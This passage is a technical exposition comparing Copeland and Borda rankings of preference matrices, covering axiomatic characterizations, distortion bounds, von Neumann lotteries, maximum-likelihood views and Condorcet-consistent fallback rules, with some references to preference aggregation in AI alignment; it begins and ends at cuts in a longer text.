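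The tournament now looks the same from every seat, so if a ranks above b, then by neutrality b must rank above the option m + 1 seats further on. Repeating this step eventually leads back to a, which would have to rank above itself, so a and b must tie. If a has more wins than b, we can usually remove the surplus to make them tie. Once we restore one of those wins, a ranks above b by monotonicity. The exception is when b has no wins and a beats b, but swapping their names and reversing that one result gives the same conclusion.

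Dominique Henriet's 1985 theorem replaces independence with independence of cycles, which requires that reversing every result in a majority cycle leave the ranking unchanged. Each option in a cycle beats one neighbor and loses to the other, so reversing the cycle doesn't change anyone's number of wins. If there are no ties and every option has the same number of wins in two tournaments, the results that differ can be split into cycles, and reversing these turns one tournament into the other. So the ranking can depend only on the numbers of wins. Neutrality then makes options with equal numbers of wins tie, and monotonicity ranks the rest by Copeland score. The theorem also allows tied pairs.

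Denis Bouyssou applied almost the same axioms to tables of numbers, such as a preference matrix, and obtained Borda. His independence axiom requires that the ranking not change when p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all rise by the same amount and the opposite entries fall to match. These shifts keep every row's sum the same, and any two matrices with the same Borda scores differ only by a combination of them. Henriet and Bouyssou both treat cycles as irrelevant to the ranking. The main difference is that Henriet's rule uses only which option wins each pair, while Bouyssou's also uses the margin.

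### Theorems that single out Borda

As Merlin reports, Peyton Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only rule for choosing winners from ranked ballots that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and two further axioms, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness means that a lone voter's favorite wins. Cancellation means that if every pair of options is tied, all the options tie for the win.

Young later proved that any rule satisfying anonymity (it doesn't matter who cast which ballot), neutrality and reinforcement must be a scoring rule, possibly one that uses a second set of points to break ties. His geometric proof represents an electorate by the share of voters who hold each ranking. If A finishes ahead of B in two electorates, reinforcement puts A ahead in every mixture of them, so the electorates in which A is ahead form a convex region. Those in which B is ahead form its mirror image.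 A flat boundary must separate the two regions, and a weighted sum of an electorate's shares determines which side it falls on. The weights are differences between the points for two ranks.

Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, dropped the requirement that each voter have a consistent ranking. Each voter only has to choose a winner for every pair. Nitzan and Rubinstein also replaced faithfulness with monotonicity and proved that Borda is still the only ranking method that satisfies the axioms.

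1. Merge a group with its mirror image, in which every comparison goes the other way. All pairs are now tied, so by cancellation all options tie. Reinforcement then implies that if a ranks above b in the original group, b ranks above a in the mirror image.
2. Suppose two groups have the same vote differences on every pair but rank a and b differently. Merging one with the mirror image of the other ties every pair, yet reinforcement would put one of the two options ahead. So the ranking can depend only on the vote differences.
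3. For a single voter, the ranking of a and b can't depend on comparisons between other options, and Rubinstein's 1980 theorem then ranks the options by that voter's number of wins.
4. If a has at least as many wins as b in total, we can redistribute the wins among voters, without changing the total for any pair, so that a has at least as many as b on each voter's list. By reinforcement, a then ranks at least as high as b overall.

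The last step may turn consistent rankings into inconsistent ones, so it relies on allowing voters with inconsistent preferences.

Nitzan and Rubinstein also show that no axiom is redundant. Their example for reinforcement is Llull's version of Copeland with a Borda tie-break, which satisfies neutrality, monotonicity and cancellation but not reinforcement. Someone who accepts those three axioms can therefore reject Borda only by giving up reinforcement.

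A newer line of work starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required that a group's ranking of x and y depend only on how each person ranks x against y, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, any rule that always produces a ranking and satisfies this condition must either ignore some unanimous preferences or make one person a dictator.

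*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it excludes all evidence about how strongly people prefer x to y. Maskin's weaker version lets the group's ranking of x and y also depend on how many options each person places between them. Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. The Borda scores are 0.725 for x and 0.55 for y. If the first group changes its ranking to x, y, z, y's score rises to 0.775 and y wins. Borda violates Arrow's condition here because the result changes even though no voter has reordered x and y. Maskin's condition allows the change because the first group no longer places z between x and y.

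Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with anonymity, neutrality, a form of monotonicity and a mild version of reinforcement. He illustrates the proof with voters who hold only the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. If a third of the voters hold each ranking, symmetry requires a tie. The yzx voters put y two places above x, while the other two groups put x one place above y, so the tie means that one two-place preference balances two one-place preferences, as in Borda. If the share of yzx voters falls below a third, monotonicity puts x ahead of y.

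With three options, the mild reinforcement condition is necessary, and Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, studies rules other than Borda that meet Maskin's independence condition. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more options and finitely many voters, only Borda, reversed Borda, and the rule that always ties all options satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Maskin's condition. Also requiring that a unanimous preference prevail leaves only Borda. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the characterization to finitely many voters by adding an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule can be to small changes in preferences.

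### Ranked ballots and bare preference matrices

These theorems start from different kinds of data, and some of them don't apply if all we have is a preference matrix.

| Theorem | Starts from | Singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein, 1980 | One tournament without ties | Copeland |
| Henriet, 1985 | Majority results, ties allowed | Copeland |
| Young, 1974 | Ranked ballots | Borda |
| Nitzan and Rubinstein | Each voter's choice on every pair | Borda |
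| Bouyssou | One table of numbers | Borda |
| Maskin | Ranked ballots | Borda |

A preference matrix doesn't record what a voter placed between two options. One ABC ballot and one CBA ballot produce a matrix in which every entry is one half, and so do one ACB ballot and one BCA ballot. But B lies between A and C on the first two ballots, while C lies between A and B on the other two, so Maskin's condition can't be stated for the matrix alone. Plurality can't be computed from the matrix either, since A and C share the first places in one case and A and B in the other. Borda is the only scoring rule whose result can always be computed from pairwise votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls rules that need only this information "C2 rules", and Copeland is one as well.

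The Copeland theorems are about tournaments, which record only the winner of each pair and so hold even less information than a matrix. Merlin points out that the theorems don't carry over directly to rules for ranked ballots, because those rules may use information that a tournament leaves out. But David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every possible tournament is the majority result of some set of ranked ballots.

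Five of the seven axioms in the first table make sense for any preference matrix, and the table's answers for those five still hold. Participation is not one of them, because it assumes a new voter with an opinion on every pair. If the new data is a single comparison, only monotonicity applies.

Reinforcement carries over if two groups' matrices are merged by a weighted average with the same weights for every pair, because each option's Borda score is then the same weighted average of its scores in the two groups. Pooling raw comparisons can break this condition. Suppose A and B are evenly matched in two groups of raters. In the first group, A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. In the second, these figures are 60% and 50%. A is the Borda winner in both groups. But if 90% of the comparisons between A and C come from the second group and 90% of those between B and C come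 from the first, the pooled figures are 63% for A and 77% for B. B then wins with a Borda score of 0.635 to A's 0.565. Calculating a matrix for each group and averaging the matrices is safer.

### Should the size of a majority count?

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) defends the Borda winner with an extreme example. Option c beats every rival with probability 0.51. Option b always beats every rival except c, to which it loses with probability 0.51. With ten options, c has a Copeland score of 9 and a Borda score of 0.51, while b has a Copeland score of 8 and a Borda score of 0.943. If the options are T-shirt designs and the probabilities come from users choosing between two at a time, Jamieson and colleagues think it is clear that b should win.

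They add that b's win is less sensitive to estimation error. With 101 independent comparisons per pair, c would win a majority against any given rival only about 58% of the time, and against all nine less than 1% of the time. c's estimated Borda score would almost never come close to b's. This is a good practical reason to use Borda when data is scarce, but it doesn't show that b is the better choice, because the score that is easier to estimate may still be the wrong one to use.

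The example looks even better for b if each user has a consistent ranking. Everyone ranks b above the eight other designs, so the 51% who prefer c to b rank c first and b second. Exactly 51% of users prefer c to each of the other designs, so the remaining 49% must rank b first and c last. The average rank is therefore 1.51 for b and 5.41 for c.

Still, more than half of the users prefer c to everything else on the list. If b and c were the only two designs, c would win under Borda too. What gives b the victory is the presence of eight designs that nobody prefers to b. Those who care about majority rule see no reason why these should decide between b and c. (They also make it easier to influence the result by adding options or misreporting preferences, as a later section explains.)

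The other objection is that margins count people but don't measure how strongly they feel. An entry of 1.00 means that everyone prefers b to some other design, but each person may prefer it only slightly. Maskin offers a partial answer for ranked ballots. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the options, the expected difference in value between x and y is larger when a person ranks z between them, because the gap between the highest and lowest of three values is larger than the gap between neighbors. In the T-shirt example, 49% of users place eight designs between b and c, while 51% place none. This suggests that c's opponents feel more strongly, on average, than its supporters. The inference is much weaker if those eight designs are near-copies of one another.

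When the probabilities come from one judge whose choices vary, a large margin can be direct evidence of a large difference in quality, as in the Bradley-Terry model. But that model can't produce a matrix like the T-shirt one, in which the two scores rank b and c in opposite orders, so we can't simply read a margin here as a distance on one scale. A single judge could produce that matrix if b were reliably good and c's quality varied so much that c was better than everything on 51% of trials and worse than everything on the rest.

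Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable options over those that win particular direct comparisons. They also report the classic criticism that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

Either b or c can have the higher average value under the same T-shirt matrix. Suppose c's supporters value c at 10, b at 9 and the rest at 0, while c's opponents value b at 10, the rest at 9 and c at 0. The average value is then 9.49 for b and 5.1 for c. With the same pairwise preferences, c's supporters could instead value b at only 1, and c's opponents could value b at 2, the rest at 1 and c at 0. The averages would then be 1.49 for b and still 5.1 for c.

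## Choosing between the two winners

In a large test on search engines, the Copeland and Borda winners differed almost half the time. Zoghi and colleagues took random subsets of the 136 rankers from the first section, including some with a Condorcet winner, and checked how often four definitions of the best option agreed. The other two definitions were the von Neumann winner and the random walk winner. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that wins at least half the time on average against any single option. The random walk winner is the option visited most often by a random walk whose steps follow the preference matrix.

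| Pair of winners | Share of matrices in which they overlap |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and random walk | 94.81% |
| Von Neumann and random walk | 82.11% |
| Borda and von Neumann | 77.66% |
| Copeland and random walk | 56.15% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The von Neumann winner is a lottery over options, so Zoghi and colleagues counted every option with a nonzero chance in it. This makes an overlap with the von Neumann winner easier to get than an overlap with the other winners. The Borda winner was in the lottery but was not a Copeland winner in at least 26% of the matrices, and it was not in the lottery in 22%. The Copeland and von Neumann winners match almost perfectly, partly because both methods always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one.

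These percentages describe a single dataset. Every matrix in the test is part of the same 136-by-136 matrix, and the larger subsets share most of their rankers. The Copeland and Borda winners would always be the same in data that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and have no ties. Van Newenhizen (1992) proved in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* that no other system of points for ranks is more likely than Borda to put a Condorcet winner first, if all voter profiles are equally likely.

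### Average utility

When the scores disagree, we can ask which winner people value more. Suppose each person has a utility for each option, a number that measures how much they value it. A voting rule uses only comparisons, so it may choose an option with a low average utility. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best attainable average utility to the chosen option's average utility. A distortion of 4 means the rule always achieves at least a quarter of the best attainable average.

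In the classical unit-sum model, each person's utilities add up to 1 and everyone ranks the options by utility. Both scores then have unbounded distortion. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favorite among X, Y and Z, and everyone ranks W second and the other two in random order. W beats each rival by two to one, so it is the Copeland winner. It also wins by Borda, with a score of 0.67 against 0.44 for each of the others. But everyone could value their favorite at 0.99 and W at 0.01. X, Y and Z would then each have an average utility of 0.33, which is 33 times W's. This ratio has no upper limit because W's utility can be arbitrarily close to zero.

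Plurality does better in this model. With K options, its distortion grows like K², and no deterministic rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider plurality an unnatural recommendation, since few social choice theorists would defend it. They trace the problem to the fact that votes don't show how strongly people feel.

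Noisy votes contain some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes people more likely to choose the option they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time, while someone whose utilities differ by only 0.1 chooses the better option 62% of the time. People can disagree completely, so the combined preference matrix can still contain cycles.

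For this model, Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove the same upper bound on distortion for both scores in large electorates:

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is about 2.16 at β = 1, 5.07 at β = 5 and 10.00 at β = 10, for any number of options. It gets worse as voters get more accurate, because it is then harder to infer from their choices how much they care.

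### Why both scores have the same bound

Even a single majority vote can pick the option with lower average utility. Suppose β = 5, 19% of people value X at 1 and W at 0, and the other 81% value W at 0.1 and X at 0. W wins 50.5% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.081 and X's is 0.19. Weak preferences win more votes per unit of utility than strong ones because the probability curve is steepest where the two utilities are equal and flattens as the difference grows.

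The steepest slope is β/4, and the average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1 is s = 1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2. The ratio of the two is c = β/(4s). If W wins at least half its comparisons with X, then X's average utility is at most c times W's. At β = 5, c is 2.53.

Now let W be the Copeland winner and X the option with the highest average utility U(X). If W does not beat X directly, the previous section's argument about two majority steps gives a third option Y such that W at least ties with Y and Y at least ties with X. Applying the limit twice would give a distortion of c², or 6.42 at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal improve this to 2c by comparing W and X against the same opponent:

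1. Imagine an option that nobody values at all, and let z be its share of the votes against Y. W's share is at most z + (β/4)·U(W), because the curve is never steeper than β/4. W gets at least half the votes, so z ≥ 1/2 − (β/4)·U(W).
2. X's share against Y is at least z + s·(U(X) − U(Y)). X gets at most half the votes, so z ≤ 1/2 − s·(U(X) − U(Y)).
3. Together, these give U(X) − U(Y) ≤ c·U(W). W at least ties with Y, so U(Y) ≤ c·U(W) as well. Adding the two inequalities gives U(X) ≤ 2c·U(W), and 2c is the bound above.

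The proof for Borda replaces Y with the average of all options other than W and X. The Borda winner scores at least as high as X, and this fact replaces the two majorities in steps 1 and 2. The winner also scores at least one half, the average for all options, which limits the average utility of the others. Gölz and colleagues earlier proved a bound of c² for Borda.

Neither bound can be improved much when β is large. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which Borda's distortion is close to β, and Alipour and Goyal do the same for Copeland. In the Copeland example, three options form a cycle, so each has a Copeland score of 1, and a fixed tie-break order picks the one with the lowest average utility. Borda would choose the best option because its win is much larger than its loss. Worst-case utility therefore doesn't favor either score in general, but the example suggests breaking Copeland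 ties by margins rather than by a fixed order.

Alipour and Goyal also point out a weakness of distortion as a measure. It is a ratio of utilities, but people's choices depend on the difference between them. If everyone values one option at 0.10 and another at 0.01, the first is ten times as good, yet at β = 5 the second still wins 39% of their comparisons. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave the comparisons unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.18. We can't determine the zero point of utility from comparisons alone, so a distortion of 5 could mean either a serious loss or a small one.

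### When distance determines preference

Copeland has a clear advantage in metric distortion, which models voters and options as points in a common space. Each voter prefers closer options, and the aim is to minimize voters' average distance to the winner. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) report in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that with noiseless votes, Copeland's distortion is 5, while Borda's is 2K − 1 for K options, or 19 for ten.

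Borda can fail even when voters and options lie on a line and voters prefer closer options. Suppose X is at 0, W is at 1, and eight more options are just beyond W. 89% of voters are exactly at X, and the other 11% are slightly more than halfway to W. The first group ranks X first and W second. The second group ranks W first and X last, because all eight extra options are slightly closer to them than X is. Out of a possible 9 points per voter, W averages 8.11 and X averages 8.01, so Borda picks W. But voters are on average about 0.945 away from W and 0.055 away from X, a ratio of about 17. Copeland picks X, which beats every rival with 89% of the votes.

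Noise helps both scores here too. In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, a voter's chance of preferring i to j depends on the ratio of the voter's distances to i and j, raised to a power θ. With θ = 2, Copeland's distortion is at most 2 in large elections, and its bound doesn't depend on K for any θ above 1. Borda's distortion stays bounded as K grows if θ is at most 2. For larger θ, it grows like K^(1 − 2/θ), which is the square root of K when θ = 4.

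Whether this matters depends on whether the options fit into such a space. Gölz and colleagues note that the model rules out some ordinary patterns of taste: if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y too. That may be reasonable for the location of a new school, but much less so for T-shirts or answers to a question.

### The von Neumann winner

A group that can't agree on a single winner can draw one at random. The von Neumann winner, also called a maximal lottery, is a random draw in which no option wins more than half its comparisons, on average, with the option drawn. Such a lottery always exists because it is a best mixed strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the preference matrix gives each player's chance of winning. The rules are the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage if both play their best mixed strategy.

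For the five-option matrix from the section on computing the scores, the lottery is B with probability 5/21, D with 1/21 and E with 15/21. To check it, we average the entries of rows B, D and E with these weights:

| Opponent | Calculation | Lottery wins |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (5 · 0.48 + 1 · 0.45 + 15 · 0.80) / 21 | 70.7% |
| **B** | (5 · 0.50 + 1 · 0.20 + 15 · 0.52) / 21 | 50.0% |
| **C** | (5 · 0.80 + 1 · 0.40 + 15 · 0.45) / 21 | 53.1% |
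| **D** | (5 · 0.80 + 1 · 0.50 + 15 · 0.40) / 21 | 50.0% |
| **E** | (5 · 0.48 + 1 · 0.60 + 15 · 0.50) / 21 | 50.0% |

The weights come from the cycle in which B beats D by a margin of 0.30, D beats E by 0.10 and E beats B by 0.02. In a lottery over a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 0.10 for B, 0.02 for D and 0.30 for E. A has no chance, because its narrow wins over B and D don't make up for its heavy loss to E. So Copeland picks A, Borda picks B, and the lottery most often picks E.

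A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one and never picks an option outside the Smith set. Its distortion bound is c, half the 2c bound for the two scores (2.53 instead of 5.07 at β = 5). In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, the lottery wins at least half the time against the option with the highest average utility, so the limit for a single majority vote applies directly, with the lottery's expected utility in place of W's.

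Gölz and colleagues also show that no rule can guarantee less than c on long lists if each person makes only one comparison. In their example, a small minority values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and the rest slightly. With the right group sizes, every pair ties, so the comparisons don't show which option is the valuable one. Alipour and Goyal add that a deterministic rule that uses only rounded margins can't guarantee a distortion much below 5β/8 when β is large. The lottery's bound is close to β/2, so its randomness gives it an advantage over such rules.

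The lottery's guarantee also holds when some options are unavailable or when people compare some pairs more often than others. Borda can do very badly in that situation. At β = 5, suppose 3% of people value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0, while the rest value R at 1, P at 0.2 and Q at 0. Q wins 3.6% of its comparisons with R, and P wins 3.2%. If nearly all the data on P and Q comes from comparisons with R, Q gets the higher Borda score. But if R turns out to be unavailable, P is by far the better choice, with an average utility of 0.194 against 0.03, and it beats Q 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the loss can grow exponentially with β. They are concerned with language models, where training keeps the new model close to the original one and so limits how often it can give an answer like R. (A later section explains why the usual training method ranks by Borda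 score.)

Actual losses can be far below these bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and measured distortion separately in several overlapping groups of respondents. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with one lottery for everybody and 1.08 with a method that gives different groups different lotteries.

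### Objections to deciding by lottery

The guarantee applies to the average over many draws. That suits a search engine, which can send different users to different rankers, but a committee that hires one person draws only once. In the example, it would have about a 1 in 21 chance of hiring D, who comes last under both Copeland and Borda. D is in the lottery only because D beats E. Those who lose the draw may also doubt that it was fair, so the committee would need a way to prove that it was.

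An option's chance of winning can also fall when it does better in a comparison. If B beat D 90% of the time instead of 80%, the weights of B, D and E would become 5/26, 1/26 and 20/26, and B's chance would fall from 23.8% to 19.2%. This happens because a larger margin between B and D adds to the weight of E, the third member of the cycle. Under Copeland and Borda, doing better in a comparison never hurts an option.

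The lottery is also sensitive to close results. If E beat B 49% of the time instead of 52%, the new lottery would pick A with probability 1/33, B with 30/33 and E with 2/33, so E's chance would drop from 71% to 6%. Even so, the old lottery would still win at least 47.9% of the time against any option. An error in the estimates can greatly change the lottery while barely reducing its expected wins, but anyone who has to explain the decision will find this sensitivity hard to defend.

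### Guessing a true best option

Average utility is the wrong standard if the options have a true order and voters are only trying to recognize it. In Condorcet's simple model of this case, a voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half. The most likely true ranking is then the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, which is Kemeny's ranking. But the option most likely to be best is not always at the top of that ranking.

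Peyton Young argued in 1988 that if p is only slightly above one half, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be the best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) extends this result to a more general noise model. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports that for p close to 1, Young's answer was the option whose worst pairwise result is the least bad. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, believe Young's analysis was flawed because it treated the comparisons as independent, which they can't be if every voter must submit a consistent ranking.

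Elkind and Shah work out a version in which the comparisons are independent and the true pairwise results may contain cycles, so the best option is the one that truly beats all the others. Let a get d more votes than b (d is negative if a loses), and let φ = (1 − p)/p. If a and b were equally likely beforehand to be the better of the two, the probability that a is truly better is 1/(1 + φ^d). The probability that a is the best option is the product of these probabilities over all its rivals.

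When p is near one half, the logarithm of each factor changes in proportion to d. Only the sum of the vote differences then matters, so the Borda winner comes first. When p is near 1, every win is practically certain to be correct, and a loss by d votes contributes a factor of about φ^d. The most likely best option is then the one that loses by the fewest votes in total, counting only its losses. (If the truth has to be a ranking, it is instead an option at the top of a Kemeny ranking.)

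The T-shirt example from the previous section shows both cases. With 100 votes per pair, design c beats each of its nine rivals by 51 to 49, and b loses to c but beats the other eight by 100 to 0. If p = 0.6, each of c's wins has a 69% chance of being correct, so c has only a 3.7% chance of truly beating every other design. The chance for b is 31%, because only its loss to c has to be wrong. If p = 0.9, the chances are 90% for c and 1% for b. The best guess is b when p is below about 0.68 and c when p is higher.

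The example also shows how restrictive Condorcet's model is, because no single value of p could plausibly produce both 51-to-49 and 100-to-0 results. Similar options should be harder to tell apart than very different ones. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* relaxes the assumption of a single p and derives a rule that doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner either. Borda is the best guess only when p is small enough, and Elkind and Shah show that no single cutoff works for every number of votes, because repeating each vote many times has the same effect as making the voters more accurate.

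In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) start from a voting rule and ask whether any kind of noise would make it pick the most likely winner. They assume that votes are independent and that the same noise affects every voter. Borda picks the most likely winner if the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the true best option. With three options, voters then put the best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. If an option is the true best, the probability of all the ballots is proportional to 2 raised to that option's total points, so the most likely winner is the option with the highest Borda score.

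No such model exists for Copeland. If a is the most likely winner given one set of votes and also given another, it must be the most likely winner given both, because the likelihoods multiply. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two groups of voters that each produce the same Copeland winner, a, but together produce another, b, so Copeland fails reinforcement, discussed in the previous section. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) points out that the likelihood argument, combined with Young's theorem on scoring rules, also excludes such a model for every other neutral and continuous rule for choosing winners that is not a scoring rule.

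In Condorcet's model, with independent comparisons and a true ranking, the preference matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so both scores will identify the best option given enough votes. Copeland discards evidence, though, because it counts a 51-to-49 result the same as a 100-to-0 one. If the scores still disagree when votes are plentiful, the cause is more likely to be real differences between people, or options that are good in different ways, than noise.

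### Matching the score to the use

The choice can depend on how the winner will be used. If it will face randomly chosen rivals from the list in single comparisons, as an advertisement does when it appears next to a random competitor, its Borda score is its expected success rate. If a large group will decide each contest by majority vote, as when a committee's proposal may face a vote against any of several alternatives, only the number of rivals it beats matters, which is its Copeland score.

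Borda is also the better choice when judges are looking for a correct answer and comparisons are few, as when three doctors compare possible diagnoses. Borda suits a list where every option deserves equal weight as an opponent, because each one affects the average. A long, carelessly assembled list is a reason to prefer Copeland, and so is a list that an interested party can add to.

Copeland makes more sense when a majority has the right to decide and could overturn the result. If the Copeland winner loses to another option, the group can still defend its choice with the two majority steps from the previous section. The Borda winner may have no such defense, and a majority that preferred another option is unlikely to be satisfied that the winner did well on average.

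A lottery is worth considering when the same decision comes up many times and nobody minds that the result varies. Of the three methods, only the lottery reaches the best possible worst-case bound on average utility. It also works when people compare some pairs far more often than others.

The decision may be easier with only three or four options. If there are no tied pairs and no Condorcet winner, Copeland always produces a tie for first place, so it needs a tie-break. If the tie-break is the Borda score, the two methods pick different winners only when the Borda winner is not among the options tied for first. That can't happen with three options, because all three are tied.

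## Testing for a Condorcet winner and combining it with a fallback

Someone who wants to pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one still needs a rule for when there isn't. In 1958, the economist Duncan Black proposed falling back on the Borda winner. As Barberà and Bossert note in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* (2025), Pierre Daunou had made a similar proposal in 1803, but his fallback was to exclude any Condorcet loser and then use plurality voting.

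Several other rules choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, without testing for it first. The table shows their results for the five-option matrix with no Condorcet winner from the section on computing the scores.

| Rule | Winner in the example | Always in the Smith set? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | B | No | The Smith set; the criterion changes abruptly |
| Copeland | A | Yes | All information about margins; it often ties |
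| Copeland, ties broken by Borda | A | Yes | Information about margins, except in ties |
| Borda within the Smith set | B | Yes | Monotonicity, if we recalculate the scores |
| Nanson | E | Yes | Monotonicity |
| Baldwin | E | Yes | Monotonicity and reversal symmetry |

Like every Condorcet rule, all six also fail reinforcement and, with four or more options, participation.

### How the combined rules work

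Black's rule first looks for a row of the preference matrix in which every entry is above one half. If there is none, it picks the option with the highest Borda score on the full list. That option can be outside the Smith set, as a three-voter example in Electowiki's *Black's method* shows. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick called the rule "somewhat ad hoc" in 1978 because Black had not derived it from any properties that a voting rule should have. Barberà and Bossert have since found axioms for it, starting from the fact that Condorcet and Borda agree about any two options next to each other on every ballot.

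Copeland needs no separate test for a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner always has the most wins. When several options tie for the most wins, we can choose the one with the highest Borda score, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) does. Another tie-break, which *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) calls second-order Copeland, adds up the Copeland scores of the rivals that each tied option beats. Second-order Copeland can't separate three options that beat each other in a cycle, but Borda usually can.

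The rule that uses Borda within the Smith set starts with a group of one Copeland winner and adds every option that some member of the group fails to beat. It repeats this step until the group stops growing, then picks the member with the highest Borda score. This rule needs no separate test either, because a Condorcet winner is always alone in the Smith set.

To pick a winner from the Smith set, we can use Borda scores from the full list or recalculate them among the set's members. Full-list scores let options outside the Smith set influence which member wins. Recalculated scores avoid this, but an option can then lose by doing better. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with 0.60, and C beats A with 0.51. D beats A with 0.51, E beats D with 0.51, A beats E with 0.90, and B and C each beat D and E with 0.51. All five options are in the Smith set, and A wins with a Borda score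 of 0.598, mostly because of its large win over E. If A improves to beat D with probability 0.51, D and E drop out of the Smith set. A's win over E no longer counts, and B wins by 0.545 to 0.50. With full-list scores, this improvement can't make A lose, because A's score rises, no other score does, and no new options enter the Smith set.

### Repeated elimination by Borda score

Baldwin's rule removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining options, and repeats until one is left. In each round, Nanson's rule removes every option with a score of one half or less. A variant removes only those below one half. Both rules need only the preference matrix, since removing an option means deleting its row and column.

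In the five-option example, Nanson's rule removes A, C and D at once, and E then beats B with probability 0.52. Baldwin's rule removes D, then C, then A, and reaches the same result. The two rules can disagree. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives 17 ballots on which a has 16 Borda points, b has 15 and c has 20. Black's and Nanson's rules both elect c. Baldwin's rule removes only b at first and then elects a, which beats c by 9 votes to 8.

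Neither rule removes an option that scores above one half. Every member of the Smith set beats every option outside it, so while options of both kinds remain, the members' average score is above one half and at least one member survives the round. The final winner is therefore always in the Smith set. Goto and Nakada (2026) prove in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that one half is the highest safe cutoff. A Condorcet winner can score barely more than that, so a higher cutoff could remove it.

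Under elimination rules, an option can lose because it does better against another option. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with probability 0.70 and C beats A with probability 0.55. Baldwin's rule removes C, and A then wins. If A beat B with probability 0.90 instead, B would have the lowest Borda score and be removed first, and A would then lose to C. The same happens under Nanson's rule if we add a fourth option that loses to A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.52 and 0.80, respectively.

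The original three-option matrix also shows that Baldwin's rule fails reversal symmetry. If every preference is reversed, B is eliminated first and A then beats C, so A wins under both the original and the reversed preferences. Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, report that Nanson's rule does satisfy reversal symmetry. They also list places that have used the two rules, including the University of Melbourne from 1926 to 1982. The city of Marquette, Michigan, stopped using this kind of election in 1933 because the counting was too complicated.

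### The jump at one half

In the earlier example of ten T-shirt designs, c beats each rival with probability 0.51 and b always beats everything except c, so Black's rule picks c. If c's probability of beating one of the other eight designs drops to 0.49, there is no Condorcet winner and Black's rule picks b, even though c's Borda score falls only from 0.510 to 0.508 and b's stays at 0.943.

Any rule that names a single winner must switch from one option to another at some point as the comparisons change. When Borda switches, the two options have equal Borda scores, so by that measure it hardly matters which one wins. Black's rule can switch from c to b because a comparison that doesn't involve b changes which criterion the rule uses. At that point b is far ahead on average, but a majority still prefers c to b.

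Copeland with full-list Borda scores as a tie-break also switches to b, because b and c now tie at eight wins each. Borda within the Smith set switches to b too. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules still pick c if the other eight designs are about equally good, because b and c are then the last two left and c beats b.

The jump also gives dishonest voters more power. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measure this power by how many honest copies of their own ballot a voter would have to add to do at least as well as with their best lie. With K options and n voters, the worst case is K − 2 copies under Borda and n − 1 under Black's rule. For ten options and 1,001 voters, that is 8 copies under Borda and 1,000 under Black's rule.

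### A test with three verdicts

With a limited number of comparisons, we can't be certain whether there is a Condorcet winner. The estimated preferences may contain a cycle even if the true preferences have none, or show a winner that doesn't exist.

We can name i the Condorcet winner once we confirm that it beats all K − 1 rivals, and we can rule out a Condorcet winner once we confirm that every option loses to at least one other. With ten options, nine decided pairs can be enough to name a winner and ten can be enough to rule one out, so most of the 45 pairs may never need a clear result.

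Suppose i has won a share q of its n comparisons with j. We count i's win over j as confirmed once q − c(n) > 1/2, where

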